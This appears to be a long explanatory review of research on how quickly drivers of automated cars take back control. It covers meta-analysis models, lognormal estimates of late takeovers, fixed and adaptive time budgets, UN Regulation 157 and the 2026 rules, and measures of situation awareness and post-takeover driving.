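If the driver is holding the screen and has to allow for other cars, the model adds 0.231 and 0.182 to the logarithm of the takeover time, or 0.413 in total. This multiplies the time by e^0.413, or about 1.51, so the new estimate is 2.15 × 1.51, or about 3.25 seconds. Separately, the device would have added 0.56 seconds and the traffic 0.43. Together they add about 1.10 seconds, slightly more than the sum of the two, because their effects multiply. If the same takeover were not urgent, the estimate would rise to about 5.2 seconds.

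The result is an average for a whole study, and studies that match on every condition in the model still differ a good deal. The model's between-study variance is 0.136 on the logarithmic scale, or a standard deviation of 0.37. Takeover times in a study one standard deviation slower than average would be about 45% longer, which is nearly as large an effect as the handheld device and the traffic combined. Differences in driving speed, the loudness of the request or how tired the drivers were might explain some of this, but too few papers recorded them. Individual drivers also vary around their own study's average, and Zhang and colleagues found that this spread tends to be wider in studies with longer average times.

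### Why people take longer when they have longer

Drivers with longer time budgets take control an average of 1.35 seconds later, even though a driver with ten seconds to respond can put a phone down just as quickly as a driver with five. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction between ability and motivation, which the traffic psychologist Heikki Summala drew in a review of braking times in ordinary driving. How quickly people respond depends on both, and they don't always need to respond as fast as possible. Drivers with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust the seat before they touch the controls.

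On this account, an urgent trial comes close to measuring how fast people can take over, while a relaxed trial also measures how long they choose to wait. Some conditions, such as holding a phone, mainly affect ability, because they delay even drivers who want to hurry. Others, such as a countdown with 50 seconds left, mainly affect motivation.

Drivers use little of the extra time when they are given longer to take over. In a trial by Wu and colleagues that Liang and colleagues cite, mean takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds with time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds. Multiplying the budget by five added only about a second. This fits the idea that people spend a little longer looking around when they can, and then act. In some trials the effect disappears. Clark and Feng, for example, found slightly faster takeovers with 7.5 seconds than with 4.5.

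Part of the effect may also come from leaving drivers who never respond out of the averages. But that cannot explain a result by Payre and colleagues that Eriksson describes in his doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017). Drivers took 8.7 seconds on one occasion and 6.8 on a later one, with a 30-second budget both times. The later takeover followed an emergency in which they had only two seconds' warning. They may have hurried because they now expected trouble, although practice probably helped too.

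Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, removed the deadline to study routine handovers, such as leaving a motorway, which they expected to be much more common than emergencies. Twenty-six people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulated car at 70 mph in moderate traffic. From time to time an icon appeared and a recorded voice asked them to resume control. There was no obstacle, and the experimenters had told them to comply only when they felt it was safe. They watched the road in one drive and read *National Geographic* in another.

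| | Watching the road | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.97 s | 3.18 s |
| Median | 4.57 s | 6.06 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 20.99 s |

The fastest and slowest times here are single responses, so the range is not directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, which consists of group averages. The medians are more informative. Even drivers who were watching the road took nearly two seconds longer than the meta-analysis's average of 2.72 seconds, despite frequent practice. Each drive included about a dozen requests to take over, alternating with requests to switch the automation back on, and drivers received one or the other every 30 to 45 seconds.

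The lack of urgency accounts for much of the difference. For a non-urgent takeover in traffic from a Level 3 car with a spoken request, Zhang and colleagues' model predicts about 3.7 seconds when the driver has no other task and 5.2 seconds when the driver is holding something to read. The rest of the difference may come from the equipment, because drivers could take over by steering, using the pedals or pressing a button on a tablet in the centre console, which takes longer to reach than the wheel.

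Reading added about 1.5 seconds to the median takeover time, and Eriksson attributes part of that delay to putting the magazine down. Reading does not explain the very slow responses, since the slowest came from a driver with nothing to read. That driver may have been waiting for a better moment or may have missed the request. These two possibilities have very different implications for safety, but the takeover time alone is not enough to tell which occurred.

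### Professional test drivers

The fastest times from real roads come from people whose job is to supervise automated cars. California required companies testing such cars to report each disengagement, meaning each time the automation switched off or the driver switched it off. In the early years the reports also had to state how long the driver took to resume control, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019). Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi analysed the reports from 2014 to 2017. The average takeover time was 1.14 seconds overall, and manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The overall average is close to the bottom of that range, presumably because the companies with fast times supplied most of the events. Google alone reported 272 events, with an average of 0.84 seconds, according to Eriksson.

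Besides being paid to watch the road, these drivers have no phone or magazine in their hands, and after many disengagements they are likely to know where the car tends to have trouble, so they can often anticipate the next disengagement. Zhang and colleagues found that each of these other advantages shortens takeover times among ordinary drivers too.

Their model gives some idea of how much attention alone contributes. It estimates a takeover time of about 1.5 seconds for an ordinary driver in a Level 2 car who has no other task and hears a warning in an urgent situation with no traffic. That is most of the way from 2.72 seconds to 1.14, before allowing for training or experience. The buyer of a Level 3 car is in a very different position, because the car's main attraction is being able to do something else on the way.

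## Setting the time a supervisor is allowed

The manufacturer of a Level 3 car has to decide how much warning to give before the car reaches a limit. The average takeover time is a poor guide, because accidents come from the slow takeovers, and even twice the average can be too short for those. Takeover times are skewed to the right because a driver needs some minimum time to put down a phone and steer, but can take almost any amount longer. In Eriksson and Stanton's trial without a deadline, the slowest driver watching the road took more than five times as long as the median. Liang and colleagues report in their review of 100 articles that takeover times typically have this shape, on real roads as well as in simulators.

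### Counting the drivers who are too late

An invented example gives an idea of the numbers. Suppose takeover times average 3.0 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5. That is close to what Körber and colleagues measured among young drivers in moderate traffic (3.32 and 1.44 seconds). Suppose also that the times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. The variance and mean of that bell curve are:

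σ² = ln(1 + (1.5 / 3.0)²) = 0.223, so σ = 0.472

μ = ln 3.0 − σ²/2 = 0.987

The median takeover time is e^μ, or about 2.7 seconds. Higher percentiles are e^(μ + zσ), where z is the number of standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve. The 95th percentile (z = 1.645) is 5.8 seconds, the 99th (z = 2.326) is 8.1 and the 99.9th (z = 3.090) is 11.6.

Solving the formula for z gives the share of drivers who would miss a given budget. For seven seconds, z = (ln 7 − 0.987) / 0.472 = 2.03, and about 2% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. For ten seconds, z is 2.78 and the share is about 0.3%. If 100,000 cars each issued one request a month, about 2,100 drivers would miss a seven-second budget each month and about 270 would miss a ten-second one. An engineer who ignored the skew and applied a bell curve to the times themselves would expect fewer than two drivers in a million to miss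 the ten-second budget.

Even the lognormal figures are too optimistic, because they count a takeover as successful if the driver first steers or brakes just before the budget ends. In a study by Li and colleagues, cited in the review, drivers needed at least four seconds after taking over to keep collisions below a chosen rate. With a seven-second budget, that leaves three seconds to take over, and 41% of the drivers in the example are slower than that. A ten-second budget leaves six seconds, and about 4% are too slow.

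Takeover times also change with the budget, since people tend to take longer when they have more time. If three extra seconds of warning raised the average takeover time to 3.5 seconds, and the spread grew in proportion, 0.7% of drivers would miss the ten-second budget, compared with 0.3% if the distribution stayed the same.

Drivers who never respond are missing from the distribution of takeover times. If 1% of drivers did not respond, the failure rate could not fall below 1% however long the time budget was. Sleeping drivers are the clearest case. Their response times have little to do with those measured in people who were awake, so the car has to detect sleeping drivers some other way.

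| Assumption | Too late with 7 s | Too late with 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.1% | 0.27% |
| Average rises to 3.5 s with the longer budget | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 1% of drivers never respond | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Drivers need 4 s after taking over | 41% | 4.4% |

Trials can't easily check percentages this small. When nobody fails in n separate takeovers, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 0.3% of drivers miss a time budget would therefore take 1,000 people with one takeover each and no failures. The studies in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis had an average of 35 participants. A 99.9th percentile from a trial of that size is an extrapolation from the middle of the distribution, so it depends on the shape the analyst assumed.

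### Fixed and adaptive budgets

Most researchers have looked for a single time budget that works. Liang and colleagues tabulate eleven studies, whose recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers valued different things. Wan and Wu wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe, and found ten seconds acceptable. Yin and Pan asked elderly drivers about their experience and found that they preferred 45 seconds to 15. The suitable budget also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker judged seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

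The recommendations have another weakness, which Liang and colleagues do not discuss. Eight of the eleven studies recommended the longest budget they tested, or at least that much. An experiment that finds seven seconds better than four does not show that seven is enough.

Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed budget suits every driver and situation. They describe an inverted U in which takeovers improve as the budget grows beyond the time the driver needs, reach a peak, and then gradually get worse. They drew this curve from the general pattern of earlier findings and have not yet fitted it to data. The outcome it describes combines safety with comfort and efficiency. For safety alone, extra time seems to make little difference beyond a certain point. Very early requests may still carry some risk because, as Huang and Pitts warned, drivers can mistake them for false alarms and ignore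 them.

The alternative is to adapt the budget to the driver and the situation:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the predicted takeover time. A car could make this prediction from the traffic around it, sensors in the steering wheel and pedals, and a camera that follows the driver's gaze. Liang and colleagues used the ten tabulated studies that reported takeover times to calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. But they obtained the buffer by subtracting takeover times from recommended budgets, so it largely depends on which budgets the experimenters chose to test.

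In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) used a driving simulator to look for the right buffer. Fifty-seven people aged 18 to 72 rode along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h while doing a memory task. Seven seconds before the car would have run into a crash in its lane, three beeps and a written message prompted them to take over, and they then had to change lanes. Each person did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three versions of the memory task. In denser traffic, drivers braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt more at risk.

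Nobody crashed, but 57 people are too few to rule out a high failure rate. By the 3/n rule, this result is compatible with up to about 5% of drivers failing. Counting each takeover separately would give a lower figure, but the same people made them all and could have learned from each one.

After every takeover, the drivers indicated how much more or less time they would have liked. They generally wanted more than seven seconds in total, and drivers who took over more slowly wanted more time. The buffer they preferred, meaning the time left after the takeover, varied less, with a median of 6.35 seconds for quicker takeovers and 5.30 seconds for those that took about three seconds or more. Liang and colleagues turned these medians into a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to three seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. A driver predicted to take two seconds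 would get 8.35 seconds, and one predicted to take four would get 9.30.

The rule matched the drivers' preferred budgets better than a flat seven seconds did. The average error was 13% smaller, and a measure that gives large errors more weight was 16% smaller. This is a weak test, because the rule came from the same drivers' preferences. Seven seconds was also less than most of them wanted, so a flat nine seconds might have done just as well. No driver in the experiment experienced an adaptive budget. Oddly, the rule would also give a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds a budget of 9.35 seconds, but a slightly slower driver, at 3.1 seconds, only 8.40.

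Liang and colleagues also report that safety and comfort were best with buffers of five to six seconds. Every budget in the experiment was seven seconds, so a buffer of five or six seconds meant that the driver had taken over in one or two. These quick drivers braked more gently and felt safer. Adaptive budgets are based on the assumption that slow drivers would do the same if they had more time, but this result does not show that.

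The car can adapt the time budget only when it detects the limit well in advance. It can prompt the driver early about a motorway exit, but not about another car that suddenly cuts in. Liang and colleagues accept this and propose their scheme mainly for situations that are not time-critical. In time-critical ones, they write, the car should issue a request or take evasive action immediately.

### Regulation 157 and the ten-second wait

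Regulators have dealt with drivers who are slow to take over mostly by requiring the car to handle the situation without them. The main international rule for Level 3 cars, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. The original version limited cars to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

Under the regulation, the car must issue a takeover request, or "transition demand", as soon as it detects an unplanned event such as roadworks or bad weather. It must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not take over, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights, slows down and stops. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or its automation has a severe failure. It should normally brake at no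 more than 4 m/s². Some cars can change lanes to reach a safer stopping place, and the others stop in their own lane.

For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the ten-second wait also applies, but the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event. Braking to a stop from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² takes nine seconds. A car that holds its speed during the wait must therefore issue the request at least 19 seconds, or about 520 metres, ahead.

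The ten seconds differ from the time budget in a typical trial because the car must keep driving safely while it waits. If an obstacle blocks its path, it has to brake even if the driver has not responded. Gold and colleagues' trial, by contrast, left the whole response to the driver. The car was travelling at 120 km/h and issued its request 167 or 233 metres from the wreck. A car can stop within those distances by braking at 3.3 or 2.4 m/s², which is gentler than the normal limit for a minimum risk manoeuvre.

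In the invented example, the cars of the 0.3% of drivers who did not take over within ten seconds would usually stop rather than crash. Stopping in a motorway lane still endangers the occupants and the traffic behind, so it matters how many drivers let it happen.

To guard against sleeping drivers, Regulation 157 also requires the car to check that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If fewer than two kinds of evidence have confirmed this in the last 30 seconds, the car warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't react within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. A driver who fell asleep immediately after the last sign of wakefulness could therefore travel for 55 seconds or more before the car began to stop, which is about two kilometres at 130 km/h. The car drives itself throughout, so the delay matters mainly if it needs help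 before then. These checks are also better at detecting sleep than distraction, since a person absorbed in a magazine still blinks and moves their head.

The provision that sets the ten seconds gives no reason for the figure, though manufacturers must document evidence for the intervals they use to judge whether a driver is available. Research provides some support for ten seconds. Melcher and colleagues gave drivers that long and recorded takeover times between 1.4 and 6.7 seconds, and Wan and Wu settled on ten after comparing six time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds. But Melcher and colleagues tested no other budget, and their slowest recorded time is a poor guide to how long the slowest driver in a thousand would take. In Eriksson and Stanton's trial, where nothing was urgent, the slowest responses took more than 20 seconds. Ten seconds is a reasonable minimum wait before a car stops itself,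 but the evidence is too weak to assume that every driver who is awake will have taken over by then.

### The rules of 2026

A UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two instruments, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

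According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the drafters came to rely less on strict tests with pass marks and more on the manufacturer's own safety management, a documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring once the cars are on the road. A manufacturer that has to justify the time it allows drivers needs good evidence about slow ones. But in April the European Commission proposed guidance on what counts as "sufficient" testing of the fallback response, and according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the revised text no longer mentioned the number of users or statistical methods for choosing a sample size. A manufacturer could follow that guidance with a trial too small to include any of the slowest drivers.

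Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want the new rules to be more explicit about takeovers. In October they proposed that the car should escalate its warnings, suspend films and other activities on its screens, and bring itself to a safer state if the driver is not "suitably engaged" when the time runs out, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulation 157 already contains similar requirements. Under the proposal, drivers would no longer need to touch the steering wheel to count as engaged, but they would have to be in a position to use the controls and to have responded appropriately to the change of control. This fits the evidence that drivers grasp the wheel almost by reflex. Any amendments may take a while, because a plan put forward in November by Australia, Canada, China, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union sets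 January 2029 as the deadline for the final drafts, according to the unofficial guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026).

China also has a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Level 3 cars will have to monitor the driver's ability to take over, and manufacturers will have to explain clearly what the system cannot do and when the user's role changes, according to Wallstreetcn's *工信部：对于L3级自动驾驶系统应具备驾驶人接管能力监测功能*. The draft that the industry ministry published in February also required a car to start reducing the risk by itself if its driver ignored a takeover request (Internet Info Agency, 2026). The ability to take over could mean more than being awake, and if manufacturers have to detect a driver who is holding a phone or has reclined the seat,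 the monitoring would also supply some of the information that an adaptive budget needs.

Monitoring cars in service could eventually provide data on thousands of takeovers by ordinary owners, including those who never respond, which simulator trials cannot do. But fewer new cars in Germany can now supply this data. Mercedes-Benz no longer offers Level 3 in its revised S-Class, and BMW has dropped it from the 7 Series, probably because too few buyers wanted a system that worked only at low speeds, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026).

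## Judging whether the supervisor understood and acted well

Takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate input, but a driver can brake or steer before knowing what is going on. To judge the takeover itself, researchers also need to measure when the driver understands the scene and when the car is back under steady control. Schwarz, Brown and colleagues point out in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control* that these can happen in any order. A driver who has been watching the road may understand the situation before touching the wheel, while one who has been reading may start steering before finding out what is in the next lane.

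How quickly drivers get their hands back on the wheel indicates little about whether they understood the situation or acted well. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, proposed that drivers return their hands and feet to the controls while they are still taking in the road, because the two tasks draw on different resources. They tested this on 89 people in a Daimler simulator, whom they classed as high, medium or low risk by how they divided their glances between a visual task and the road. A vehicle ahead then changed lanes, revealing a broken-down car about five or six seconds away, with a convoy blocking the only way round. High-risk drivers reacted later and made the wrong response more often, but they were ready at the controls as soon as the others.

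### Finding out what a driver knows

The most widely used test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks the driver, for example, how many cars were behind and which of them was catching up. The correct answers come from the simulator's record. Critics object that the method samples awareness only when the simulation stops, and that it relies heavily on memory, since a driver may have used a piece of information and then forgotten it. However, people with higher SAGAT scores do tend to perform better at the task. In a takeover trial, freezing the simulation also interrupts the manoeuvre, so it is hard to measure both what drivers knew and how well they would have driven in the same takeover.

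Eye tracking avoids the interruption. The experimenter puts a latent hazard on the route, meaning a place where a danger could emerge, such as a parked lorry hiding a pedestrian crossing. A driver who glances at the edge of the lorry has probably realised that somebody might step out. However, eye tracking misses what drivers know without looking. It can also overestimate their understanding, because drivers can glance at a hazard without understanding it, and some even crash into things they are looking at.

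### How long understanding takes

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, adapted the freeze-and-ask method to measure understanding as it builds up. Thirty-four people aged 20 to 31 watched 24 animated clips on a monitor, each showing a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars, some only in the mirrors. After each clip, participants recreated the scene by placing cars on a plan of the road, and marked how fast each was going compared with their own car.

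People placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, but the benefit levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest clip. They glanced at the mirrors less often as a clip went on, which fits the idea that they first worked out where the cars were and then attended to individual ones.

Drivers need to know the speeds of other cars as well as their positions before they change lanes. A car 30 metres behind in the next lane is no problem if it is keeping pace, but it will draw level in three seconds if it is 10 m/s faster. The experiment probably overestimates how long drivers take to notice such a car, because no car's speed differed from the viewer's by more than 2.5 m/s (9 km/h). A car that is 1.25 m/s faster gains less than four metres in three seconds, so the short clips showed little relative movement. In other respects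 the task was easier than a real takeover, because the viewers didn't have to put anything down or control a car and could give the traffic their full attention.

Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) report in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making* that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness. This agrees with the earlier result for judging positions, but drivers need longer to judge small differences in speed.

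Drivers' glances at hazards give a similar figure. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel and colleagues (2016) had drivers do a task inside the car for more than a minute without looking at the road, then resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard appeared. A control group that drove by hand throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than the drivers given four seconds. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least eight seconds to do as well as the control group.

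In a Dutch simulator experiment, 50 people played a game on a tablet during an automated drive. Those who had four seconds' notice before driving by hand looked at 29% of the latent hazards, and those who had six seconds looked at 47%. The extra two seconds clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show how far 47% falls short of normal, because drivers who steer throughout also miss some hazards and it had no such group for comparison.

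The research arm of the German insurers' association used a larger set of measures. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, put 60 people aged 20 to 76 into a simulator in four groups. One group drove by hand, one watched the automation, one read news articles on a tablet, and one played Tetris on it, which the researchers had chosen because it is hard to stop playing. Each person went through five motorway situations, and the manual drivers received a warning at the point where the others received a takeover request. Instead of averages, the researchers reported how long it took until 90% of the drivers had done something. The Tetris players were the slowest:

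| Action | Time until 90% of Tetris players had done it |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 s |
| Put hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 s |
| Looked at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

Kuehn and colleagues treat the first glances at the mirror and speedometer as signs of growing situation awareness, and conclude that drivers need 12 to 15 seconds to understand the situation. This reads a lot into the result, because the Tetris players were at most about five seconds slower than the manual drivers, who therefore also took a while to check their mirrors after the warning. Manual drivers may already have known what was behind them, or may have seen no reason to look. Only the extra five seconds can count as a delay caused by automation, and even that is uncertain because a glance at the speedometer is weak evidence of understanding.

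The researchers recommend a takeover period of more than eight seconds if at least 90% of drivers are to react correctly. That share of drivers had switched off the automation by eight seconds. By the researchers' own criterion for awareness, many of those drivers would have been in charge of the car for several seconds before they knew what was around them.

After only five minutes of automation, drivers who had been watching the road still generally reacted more slowly than manual drivers, although about 90% of them had their hands on the wheel within 2.5 seconds.

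### How long steady control takes

The usual estimate of how long drivers take to regain steady control comes from a 2014 simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues. According to Schwarz and colleagues, drivers in that experiment took around 15 seconds to regain control after a high level of automation and up to 40 seconds to steady the car completely. Those who expected the switch to manual control steadied the car sooner.

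Schwarz and colleagues used some of the same steering measures in a trial in a large moving simulator at the University of Iowa. Twenty people answered trivia questions on an iPad while the car drove. When asked to take over for an unplanned event, such as roadworks, they did so in 4.13 seconds on average. Their fine steering corrections varied more in the first 30 seconds of manual driving than in the next 30. In many cases, they took more than 20 seconds to return to looking at the road ahead 70% of the time. Schwarz and colleagues infer that there is a gap of 15 to 25 seconds when a driver is in control of the car but might miss something important.

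That gap is partly due to how they measured it, which was to calculate the share of time spent looking ahead over a moving 17-second window. If the window reaches back before the takeover, as the gradual rise in their results suggests, a driver who looked only at the road from the start would still need 12 seconds to reach 70%. Drivers who sensibly checked their mirrors would take longer. The steering result has a different problem. The roadworks, sharp bend or slow vehicle that caused the takeover fell within the first 30 seconds, and steering around such things is less even than steering afterwards. The trial also included no second emergency, so it offers no direct evidence that drivers in the gap would have missed one.

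Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, compared the car's behaviour with the driver's physiological responses. They combined two simulator studies in which 58 people made 704 takeovers on a city route, each time putting aside a puzzle game on a phone. Eye-tracking glasses recorded the drivers' pupils, and a wristband recorded their heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The researchers counted a measure as stable once it stopped changing significantly.

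| Measure | Time after takeover until stable |
|---|---|
| Deceleration, and eyes off the road | about 2 s |
| Pupil size | about 6 s |
| Variation in steering | about 8 s |
| Speed | 8–10 s |
| Heart rate | more than 10 s |
| Skin conductance | not stable by the end of measurement |

Drivers therefore seem to stay keyed up after the car has settled. Gruden and colleagues suspect that drivers would cope less well with a second surprise during that time, but did not test this. The drivers' pupils may have shrunk because their mental effort fell, as the researchers suggest, or partly because they looked from a phone to a screen of different brightness.

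The researchers never compared the drivers with their own ordinary manual driving, so "stable" in this analysis does not mean "back to normal". A driver whose steering stayed equally poor for the whole period would count as stable. The road may also have caused some of the changes, because people took over for pedestrian crossings, a complicated junction, a school area and a parking space, and any driver slows down and speeds up again in such places.

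Some other studies that Gruden and colleagues review found much slower recovery. Kim and colleagues asked drivers to say "stable" once they felt fully in control, which took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three experiments. People presumably wait until the car has been steady for a while before they say it. In another study, about a quarter of drivers still spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane over five minutes after the takeover.

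In most of these trials, drivers chose when to take over, so those who felt unready could wait. Pampel, Large and colleagues removed that choice in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*. Sixteen people in a simulated traffic jam had either 5 or 50 seconds' notice, and the automation kept control until the time was up. In the minute that followed, the drivers with longer notice controlled their speed better and appeared more aware of the situation. Playing a tablet game beforehand made both worse. But in the first ten seconds, drivers who had been playing kept to their lane better than those who had not, though with so few people this may be chance.

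Given these differences in method, ten seconds is a reasonable estimate of how long drivers take to regain basic control in a routine takeover, though some clearly need much longer. The 40-second figure is better read as an upper value from one experiment than as the time a typical driver needs.

### Scoring the manoeuvre

Researchers commonly use three quantities from the simulator's records to score how safely a person drives after a takeover. Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it, so it estimates the time left before impact if the car and the obstacle keep their current speeds. Researchers usually report its minimum during the manoeuvre. Peak acceleration is the hardest braking or swerving. Lane deviation is the car's distance from the centre of its lane, or how much that distance varies.

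The interpretation of each of these measures depends on the situation. A high peak acceleration can come from a panicky swerve or from an emergency stop that the driver had to make. Lane deviation is meaningless when the driver is changing lanes. A low time to collision is almost always a bad sign, but it may reflect how late the car issued its takeover request rather than how well the driver responded.

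Zeeb and colleagues' 2016 paper, *Is take-over time all that matters?*, used a situation in which lane deviation was a suitable measure. Seventy-nine people rode in a simulated Mercedes while writing an email, reading news, watching a video or doing nothing. In one takeover, the lane markings faded on a bend and the driver had four seconds before the automation switched itself off. As soon as it was off, a gust of wind pushed the car to the left for ten seconds, so the driver had to steer to stay in the lane.

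All the groups grasped the wheel about equally soon, but over those ten seconds, drivers with no task averaged 20 cm from the lane centre, compared with 28 cm for those who had been reading news and 29 cm for those who had been watching a video. Late takeovers might explain the video result, since 56% of the viewers let the four seconds run out, compared with 36% of the drivers with no task. But the news readers let the time run out slightly less often than the drivers with no task, so their steering itself seems to have been worse.

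Eight or nine centimetres would rarely matter by itself in a motorway lane. Drivers' impressions were a poor guide to their performance. They rated the video the least distracting of the three tasks and the email the most, but the email writers' lane-keeping was not significantly worse than that of drivers with no task.

Traffic has a much larger effect. In a simulator experiment at the Technical University of Munich, 72 people each took control three times at 120 km/h, with seven seconds to avoid a stopped vehicle. The neighbouring lanes had zero, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre.

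| Average | No traffic | 10 vehicles/km | 20 vehicles/km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 2.57 s | 3.42 s | 3.51 s |
| Minimum time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.72 s | 1.59 s |

Drivers put their hands on the wheel equally quickly in all three conditions. Pampel and colleagues suggest that the longer takeover times arose because drivers needed more time to look around and understand the scene. If so, the delay was sensible, but it used time they needed for the manoeuvre. More than 10% of the takeovers in traffic ended in a crash, significantly more than on the empty road. Half of the drivers had been playing a spoken guessing game that stood in for a phone call, but the game had no significant overall effect.

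The experiment had no manual group, so part of the danger may have nothing to do with automation. Any driver who suddenly meets a stopped vehicle has more trouble avoiding it when other cars are alongside. Kuehn and colleagues included a manual group and found that it had collisions and critical situations to a similar extent. Drivers coming out of automation also braked as promptly as manual drivers when something critical happened just after the takeover request, and they kept at least as much distance from the car in front. The distracted drivers drove somewhat more slowly, possibly out of caution.

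Weaver and DeLucia (2022) pooled 51 experiments in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, covering the quality of takeovers as well as their speed. Drivers took over worse when they had been doing another task, particularly one that uses the same resources as driving, such as reading, which also needs the eyes. The evidence that shorter time budgets harm takeovers was weak, perhaps partly because most trials are small. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover did not help, at least in the forms experimenters had tried.

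### Takeovers on real roads

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected recordings from everyday driving with partial automation (Level 2), whereas simulator trials use emergencies set up by experimenters. Their dataset, ADAS-TO, holds 16,446 takeover clips from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. Each 20-second clip combines video of the road with the car's speed, the driver's inputs and the state of the automation. Many of the drivers were volunteers who used or recorded with openpilot, a driver-assistance system that owners can add to their cars.

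Most takeovers in ordinary driving have a simple reason, such as a turn or a red light. Wang and Zhou removed these and kept 6,206 clips in which the driver stayed in the lane or continued to follow another vehicle. Many clips had no takeover request, so they measured everything from the moment the automation disengaged.

In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the automation disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds. Braking commonly switches these systems off, so in many cases the driver presumably ended the automation by braking. In a typical simulator trial, by contrast, the automation disengages first and the driver responds. These drivers had therefore noticed something and decided to act before the recorded transfer of control, and the data do not show when that process began.

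Wang and Zhou then examined 2,031 events in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before, so the danger usually kept growing briefly after the human took control. In events with braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

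Time to collision can keep falling even when the driver is braking competently. If *s* is the gap and *c* the closing speed, time to collision is *s*/*c*. Wang and Zhou show that it begins to rise only when the driver is reducing the closing speed at a rate greater than *c*²/*s*. Suppose the gap is 30 metres and the closing speed is 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 3.0 seconds and the threshold is 10²/30, or 3.3 m/s². A driver who reduces the closing speed at 2.5 m/s² will stop closing after four seconds with ten metres to spare. But the time to collision first falls to about 2.8 seconds, because the gap initially shrinks by a larger proportion each second than the closing speed does.

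The 78.5% is therefore a poor measure of how many drivers reacted badly, but it does show that a car's safety systems should not treat the danger as over when the driver first touches the brake. Wang and Zhou suggest that the car should keep checking whether the driver is braking hard enough, and Kuehn and colleagues want emergency braking to stay available after a takeover. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three quarters of these conflicts ended within five seconds, because the car stopped closing the gap or the time to collision returned to its earlier level. The median was 2.1 seconds. They can't tell how the same conflicts would have developed if the automation had stayed on.

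Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 takeover cases that they had selected for low safety margins, violent movements or strong reactions. In 43% of these, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path, and in two fifths of those, the time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. Because they selected the cases partly for being dangerous, these percentages do not measure how often ordinary takeovers are dangerous.

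The largest gap in the data concerns drivers who never intervened, because a clip exists only if the automation went from on to off. Suppose 100 drivers approach a stopped lorry that their cars have failed to detect, and 95 brake. ADAS-TO could contain 95 takeovers, possibly all good, without any sign that five drivers were missing. Those five, who might have been asleep or looking at a phone, are the ones a safety engineer most needs to know about. Simulator averages that leave out drivers who crash without responding have the same flaw, but the experimenter at least knows how many people took part.

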